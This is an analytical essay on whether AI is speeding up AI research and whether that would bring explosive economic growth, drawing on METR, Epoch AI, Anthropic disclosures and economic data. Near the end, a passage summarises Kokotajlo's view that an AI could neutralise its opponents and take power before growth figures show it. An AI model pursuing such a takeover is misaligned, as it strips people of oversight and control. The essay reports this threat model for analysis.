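Cutting computing power by 90% would slow progress in all three cases, so an experiment would need many teams to tell them apart. A large increase in thinking would be far more informative and closer to what would happen if AI automated research. Nobody can hire 100 times as many experts for a trial, but a company could run a similar test with AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. It could give one group of agents 100 times as many tokens as another, and both the same computing power for experiments. If the group with more tokens got little further, experiments could be the bottleneck, or the agents could have run out of ideas. Letting both groups run more experiments would help distinguish these explanations.

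Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Measuring this would test both the claim that small experiments are enough and Gundlach and colleagues' long extrapolation. It would be the most expensive experiment, because testing each method requires a training run close to the size of a leading model's, and only a few companies have the chips for that.

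## Whether AI progress has already sped up

No company has published results from such experiments. But AI has been writing most of the code at leading companies for about a year. If the research loop is getting stronger, new models should be improving faster than they used to, and by most public measures they appear to be. It is much harder to tell how much of this comes from AI's help with research, because a single advance in training methods can also speed up progress for a while.

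### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. They succeed less often on longer ones, and METR fits a curve to the decline, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half. If k is 1, a model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

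*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, March 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second. Either rate alone is ordinary exponential growth, so the acceleration is the change from the first rate to the second.

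The time horizon of the best public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the headline figure. But METR switched to harder tasks in between, because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old ones, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, much like new hires, and that someone familiar with the work would often be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. On tasks close to its time horizon of a little over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,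 and had mixed results on the rest.

AI does worse when people judge the work. According to METR's *Notes*, about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in one popular benchmark weren't good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks judged by people in their update. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on such tasks too, but the 3.6-month figure doesn't apply to them.

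### Higher scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI set its scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in effective compute adds roughly 6.5 points.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which corresponds to effective compute growing nearly ninefold a year. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, that would correspond to effective compute growing more than 70-fold a year, the square of the current yearly factor.

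In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the old rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months, but GPT-6 Astra had come out a couple of months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record a week later. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but their scores are consistent with faster progress.

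Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already looked for an acceleration more carefully. It compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of coding tasks. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

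Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit them best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. They started higher than other models and have improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and AI companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

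In Epoch AI's test, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well as a pair of straight lines, which represents a single change of pace. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about whether it is still speeding up.

### A sharper break at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on benchmarks, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning.

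*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This acceleration is far larger than any in the ECI or the time horizon.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the steep line. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, in about March 2026, two years of accumulated research took effect at once, and OpenAI also had plenty of unused room to train bigger models. If so, much of the steepness comes from OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing than this one.

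Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models good. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

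Since February the loss has broken its trend, but the ECI and METR's own capability index haven't. This opposite mismatch is harder to explain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. If so, a model could be much better at prediction without scoring much higher on the indices. METR describes the work as a less carefully reviewed research note, so it's best to treat the hypothesis as a guess.

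### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public measures reveal little about what causes an acceleration. Investigating the causes requires seeing what goes on inside a company, which Anthropic let METR do for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time came to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems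 or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models Anthropic hasn't released.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |
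| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row matters most for the debate about a takeoff, and METR offers two readings of it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the figures for Anthropic alone the better guide. The AECI can't show which reading is right, and Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks behind it.

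METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, it would still be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's extra help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks things other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

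Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. That is a plausible reason, since a method that doubled a company's pace would be very valuable to its rivals. But the 80% figure depends on the removed evidence much more than the twofold pace does, so it warrants less confidence.

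Other details bear on METR's independence. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. A member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR notes that companies might give it less access in future if it criticises their redactions.

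METR's finding surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Anthropic's threshold

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided automation is a plausible cause.

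Anthropic's account of how close it was to doubling the speed of its research changed within months. In April 2026, its documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, its public risk report described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and adding that a larger one seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

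METR, which had read both versions, used figures from the private one to calculate that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

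In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended them to say that it had. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore consistent with METR's estimate but doesn't confirm it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, judging by observed progress.

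### How much more researchers get done

Another way to find out whether AI is speeding up research is to measure its uplift, which is how many times as much work people get done with AI as without it. The most rigorous attempt found that AI slowed people down.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. They were 19% slower with AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of their effect today. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

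METR tried to repeat the trial in 2026 but couldn't complete it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that many programmers wouldn't join a trial that might require them to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up, so a trial without them would underestimate the benefit. Some people still reported an 18% productivity gain from this trial, but METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable figure.

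The remaining evidence comes from surveys or is indirect. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in 2026, the median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was that large.

The speedup is hard to measure partly because people do different work once they have AI. A researcher might use it to build a chart tool in one hour instead of the 25 it would have taken by hand, which makes that task 25 times faster. But if the tool is only as useful as an ordinary hour's work, which is why nobody had built it before, AI has added no value. A researcher who judges the gain by the 25 hours will still report a huge one.

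The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 is at least twice as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Its author thinks that is very unlikely. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report raised similar doubts about a staff survey, which was weak evidence because of its small sample and its framing.

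Anthropic has also published a figure that doesn't rely on people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The multiple had been 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in early 2026. Coding is only part of research, however, and Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for the whole, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026). His simplest version is

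U = M^b

where U is uplift, M is the increase in code and b is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M at 8 and b at one half, U is about 2.8.

Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on σ, which here measures how easily extra code can replace other work.

| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
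| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If other work is the bottleneck, researchers will spend less of their time coding. They could then have written eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which freed a lot of time for other work. If code easily replaces other work, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

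The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but in the 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to about 2. He also worries that some of the code may be barely useful, and that researchers may be writing more because coding has become fun. His central estimate is an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

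Research also needs computing power, so Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule that research speed rises with uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed. By the same rule, the fourfold gain that staff reported would have made research 2.1 times as fast in March, but in April Anthropic called the acceleration well short of a doubling. Either the rule or at least one of those statements must therefore be inaccurate.

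If researchers everywhere were getting much more done, discoveries should also appear faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public data in August. It found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but it found no dramatic change for optimisations such as faster algorithms. Mathematics has since advanced much further. The optimisation result is more relevant here because optimisation resembles the work of making AI more efficient, though companies may well keep their best discoveries of that kind secret.

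### Other explanations for the faster pace

Computing power is the most obvious explanation for the speedup other than AI's own help. METR rules out faster *growth* in training compute, but progress can still come in steps when a company moves to a bigger type of model. Mowshowitz notes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one can argue that scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. That is harder to believe given the internal models, whose scores keep rising at the steeper rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. On this reading, the acceleration is real but smaller than 1.9 times.

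Benchmark tuning could also explain some of the acceleration. If a company trains its models on problems like those in its favourite tests, their scores will rise faster than their general ability. But tuning would have to have increased since October 2025 to produce an acceleration, because a constant amount would raise scores both before and after that date. Public evidence neither shows such an increase nor rules it out.

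A better alternative is that Anthropic was late to reasoning training. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a further acceleration on top of reasoning training, one would expect some company to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace, but each of these two has sped up only once.

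This is a strong objection to reading the AECI as a sign of a research loop. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so a loop should have pushed OpenAI's ECI scores above trend a second time, but by late November it hadn't. OpenAI's loss figures did rise above trend in 2026, but gw's backlog could account for that.

nostalgebraist's explanation has a gap as well. It says why Anthropic's pace would double, but METR's staff saw internal data on reinforcement learning and training compute, and still put most of the *current* acceleration down to AI. They also accepted that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025, which leaves room for both stories: reasoning training could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could be keeping it going. Outsiders can't check this because of the redactions. It seems safe to conclude that Anthropic is progressing faster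 than it did in 2024 and that AI is helping. Whether AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed or 30% remains open.

### A doubled pace and a rising pace

A doubled pace wouldn't show that the research loop sustains itself, even if AI were responsible for the entire speedup. The table compares three ways things could continue, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
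|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles, then half the gain disappears each year | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| The pace doubles once and stays there | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The three rows are identical after one year, which is about as long as Anthropic's acceleration has lasted. Only the bottom row shows a self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year applies if the acceleration compounds this way.

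Cotra also explains why even sustaining a doubled pace is difficult. Since training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If researchers and experiments contribute equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a given factor requires speeding up researchers' work by the square of that factor. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers' work must speed up by a factor of roughly four to nine. Her estimate is higher than Kwa's 3.5 because it accounts for training compute, which AI doesn't speed up, while his rule covers only research.

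Cotra thinks the uplift may now need to be about ten, because the problems also get harder, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of twelve.

The growth model suggests that the requirement rises even more steeply. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled every year before the acceleration. If algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast, their efficiency grows about 16-fold a year (3^2.5), and research effort must grow 16-fold a year too. Hiring and new chips still provide the old factor of three, so AI has to supply another factor of five each year. If labour counts for half of research effort, the uplift must grow about 27-fold *every year*.

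The figure in the staff surveys rose from four to twelve in about eight months, during which the AECI rose by about 19 points if it followed the recent trend. Taken at face value, this is a gain of about 6% per point, well below the roughly 15% that the loop would need to sustain itself with r at 1. In this simple model, Anthropic's pace should therefore fall back over the next year or two. The model could easily be wrong, for example because AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment. But it can be tested. If Anthropic is still improving at twice its old pace in late 2027, without faster growth in chips or staff, then AI is contributing more than surveys and lines of code suggest.

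### What forecasters expected in 2025

The current pace is faster than people predicted a year earlier. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The experts gave it a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%.

The question was whether effective compute would grow by a larger factor in some two-year period than it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For instance, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have grown by a factor of a million in total. Matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

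METR's estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic doesn't come close to meeting this condition, because it covers one company and a single year. But the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models had already sped up the industry, whereas the forecasters had to compare with the years before. The best ECI score rose by about 7 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since. Three times the old pace would be about 21 points a year, so on this rough comparison the industry was already halfway from the old pace to triple that pace when the forecasters answered.

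The two-year period must end before 2029 to count, so it can start no later than January 2027. Superforecasters who saw today's evidence would probably say more than 8%. If the whole industry now sped up by as much as METR estimates Anthropic has, and held that pace for two years, it would pass the threefold mark without a third doubling.

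## Whether faster AI progress would bring sudden economic growth

Even if the whole industry sped up as much as METR estimates Anthropic has, economic growth might hardly change. AI progress raises growth only if models get better at work that people pay for, organisations put them to use, and the rest of production keeps up. The weak-link argument concerns the third condition, but either of the first two could fail before then.

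### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues call a capability narrow if it helps improve AI's algorithms, and broad if it raises economic output. Self-reinforcing AI progress requires only narrow capabilities. An AI that finds faster training methods can help build its successor even if it can't run a warehouse or negotiate a contract. AI research could therefore accelerate a great deal while economic output grows no faster than before.

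How much of the acceleration reaches the economy depends on an elasticity, the number of times broad capabilities double when algorithmic efficiency doubles once. If this number stays constant, broad capabilities speed up along with the algorithms. If it falls as the algorithms improve, broad capabilities accelerate less or not at all. In the example below, the pace of algorithmic improvement doubles each year while the elasticity halves.

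| | Doublings of algorithmic efficiency | Elasticity | Doublings of broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Over three years algorithmic efficiency rises 128-fold. Broad capabilities rise only 2.3-fold, and no faster in the third year than in the first.

Cunningham and colleagues think data could make the elasticity fall. Bigger models and better algorithms might be enough to beat people at optimising code, but not at practical work where nobody has collected the right data. They also admit that sorting capabilities into two groups is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably cover everything a computer can easily check, including much of mathematics and programming, and would have some economic effect through those fields.

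The record for 2026 fits this description fairly well, since AI advanced fastest in mathematics and programming and did much worse at tasks whose results people had to judge. But this doesn't show that broad capabilities have stalled. If a model became excellent at accounting this spring, most accountants would still be working the old way in autumn, and the economic figures would be the same as if the model were useless to them.

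### Growth in 2026

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). This is a slight expected slowdown in a year of very fast AI progress, but IMF economists think the AI boom has offset some of the damage from a rise of about 41% in oil prices.

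The United States economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. These rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

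None of these rates is close to the 19% a year needed to double output in four years, as Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires.

| | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| United States, IMF forecast for 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| World, OECD forecast for 2026 | 3.2% | 22 years |
| United States, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
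| Explosive growth as Erdil and Besiroglu define it | 30% | 2.6 years |

### Building AI and using it

Some of the American growth comes from building data centres, which is weak evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. In the government's first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Housing investment fell by 3.3%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall to data centres displacing home building, while Wiseman attributes it to high mortgage rates. If Rainey is right, part of the investment boom only replaced other construction.

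牛 (2026) reports in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that overall business investment grew 16.1%, according to the revised figures. Business investment makes up about a seventh of the US economy, so by a rough calculation it contributed a little over two of the 4.3 percentage points of GDP growth.

That calculation leaves out imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and many AI chips and servers come from Asia. If a company buys a server for $100 and $80 of that pays for foreign parts, investment rises by $100 but GDP by only $20. According to 牛, trade subtracted 3.2 points from third-quarter growth, more than business investment added. That figure covers all trade, including a fall in exports, so it can't all be subtracted from data centres' contribution to growth. But that contribution is clearly much smaller once imports are taken into account.

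Data centre construction also adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. Suppose it rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, with all the equipment made at home and no other spending displaced. That adds one percentage point to growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing to growth the following year. A takeoff in growth depends on supply. The IMF sees AI so far as a boost to demand, and says it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will make it a boost to supply too, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*.

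Productivity, the output from each hour of work, is therefore a better sign than GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). A later revision to GDP should add two or three tenths of a percentage point. Growth of a little over 2% is faster than in the 2010s, so AI may already be helping, but it is close to the average since the Second World War.

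### How much companies use AI

The best survey evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms had adopted AI, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary from the paper's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research. Yet nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

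Limited use of AI helps explain this. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives use AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average. If AI doubles what someone gets done in those 1.5 hours, their output over a 40-hour week rises by less than 4%, which an executive could easily miss in a firm's results. At Anthropic, by contrast, AI agents run for far more hours than the staff work.

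The paper came out in February 2026, so the answers predate most of this year's models. But the OECD's December outlook gives much the same impression. Xinhua reports that fewer than 10% of individuals use AI at work every day, and that most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it.

AI's effect might appear in employment before it appears in productivity, since a company can stop hiring as soon as it *expects* AI to do the work. Axios reported that in November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, a gap equal to about 1% of all American jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers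 name AI as a possible cause.

The timing suggests that AI is at most part of the explanation. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do very little office work without help. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI could have become the main cause later, but the total can't show whether it did. The OECD has found no evidence that AI adoption has reduced employment overall, but white-collar jobs could have declined while other jobs increased.

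### Whether output is the right yardstick

Kokotajlo thinks people rely too much on economic growth when judging how near or how fast a takeoff is. In his view, the important point is when people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. AI only has to neutralise its opponents to take power, whereas it has to spread through millions of organisations to raise world growth noticeably.

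As a historical precedent, he notes that by 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, and it was fairly clear who would shape the world's future. World output was still growing along its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850, so the shift in power came at least 150 years before it was visible in economic figures.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that the analogy is loose, because an AI takeover would differ from colonial conquest in many ways. His more general argument, which doesn't depend on the analogy, is that one needs a reason to expect two effects to arrive together if they have separate causes and delays. He doesn't claim to know whether faster growth or the point of no return would come first, and allows that growth could rise years earlier.

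Christiano has given one reason to expect economic growth to speed up before any sudden takeoff. People can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so they could put each generation of AI to work and speed up the economy before a far better one arrives. This year's evidence is rather unfavourable to this argument, because AI companies release new models every few months and most firms have yet to reorganise their work around any of them.

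Still, no other measure is a good substitute for economic output in judging whether AI has changed the economy as a whole. Output adds up haircuts, surgery and software by what people pay for them, so a model that tops benchmarks but that nobody finds useful contributes nothing. Statisticians with no stake in AI have collected the figures in roughly the same way for decades. However, output gives poor warning of dangers that don't depend on anyone buying AI products.

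GDP also misses benefits that people get for free. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than the revenue they bring in. But these benefits are too small for GDP to miss a takeoff in growth. If the economy were doubling every four years while measured growth stayed at 3.2%, the world would have to gain about $19 trillion in additional uncounted benefits every year. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion.

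### What forecasters expect

Official forecasters expect AI to raise growth somewhat. The OECD thinks it could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. The IMF has a scenario in which AI investment earns high returns and productivity rises sooner and further than in its main forecast. In that scenario, world output is 0.6% higher by 2029 than it would otherwise be, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). This is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

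The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect something similar. On average, they predict that over three years AI will raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. They therefore expect about half of the productivity gain to become extra output and half to become a smaller workforce. Employees, however, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

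World growth would need to rise by nearly 16 percentage points to reach 19%. If AI adds 0.6 points a year, the top of the OECD's range, its contribution would have to become about 26 times as large to supply that increase. Doubling the pace of AI progress would double the contribution if each improvement were worth as much as before. Each improvement would also have to become about 13 times as valuable, for example because AI starts to do whole jobs instead of parts of them.

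The official forecasts don't really address the possibility that faster AI progress would bring sudden economic growth. The IMF's main forecast even assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. Forecasts of much faster growth, such as Bayesian Investor's 30% a year by 2040, assume that AI will take over most remaining work by then.

Surveys suggest that many experts expect this to take longer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Someone who expects it around those dates has little reason to predict explosive growth in the 2030s. The survey predates most of this year's AI results in mathematics, but it isn't clear how much those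 results should change forecasts about work such as law and management.

### What interest rates would look like

Bond prices also reflect a forecast by investors, who have money at stake. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if investors expected explosive growth soon.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. They would rather spend, or even borrow against their future income. With fewer people willing to lend and more wanting to borrow, interest rates rise. Companies that expect AI to make investment extremely profitable would push them up further. The standard formula for the effect on savers is

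i = ρ + θ · g

Here i is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate of income per person, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the real interest rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 20% when growth is 19%.

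But investors are rarely certain, and a modest probability of explosive growth has a surprisingly small effect. The table shows the same reasoning for a ten-year bond, on the assumption that income grows by 2% a year for five years and then has some chance of growing by 19% a year for the next five.

| Probability that growth jumps to 19% after five years | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
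| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 11.3% |

The effect is small because a bond is worth most to its owner if the boom doesn't happen and the owner still has little money to spare, so investors give that case extra weight when deciding what to pay.

Long-term borrowing costs have risen in the large rich economies, according to 中国证券报's account of the IMF outlook. But lenders have ordinary reasons to ask for higher rates. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% this year, and public debt may soon exceed 100% of world output. Heavy corporate borrowing for AI data centres could also be raising rates, even if no one expects explosive growth.

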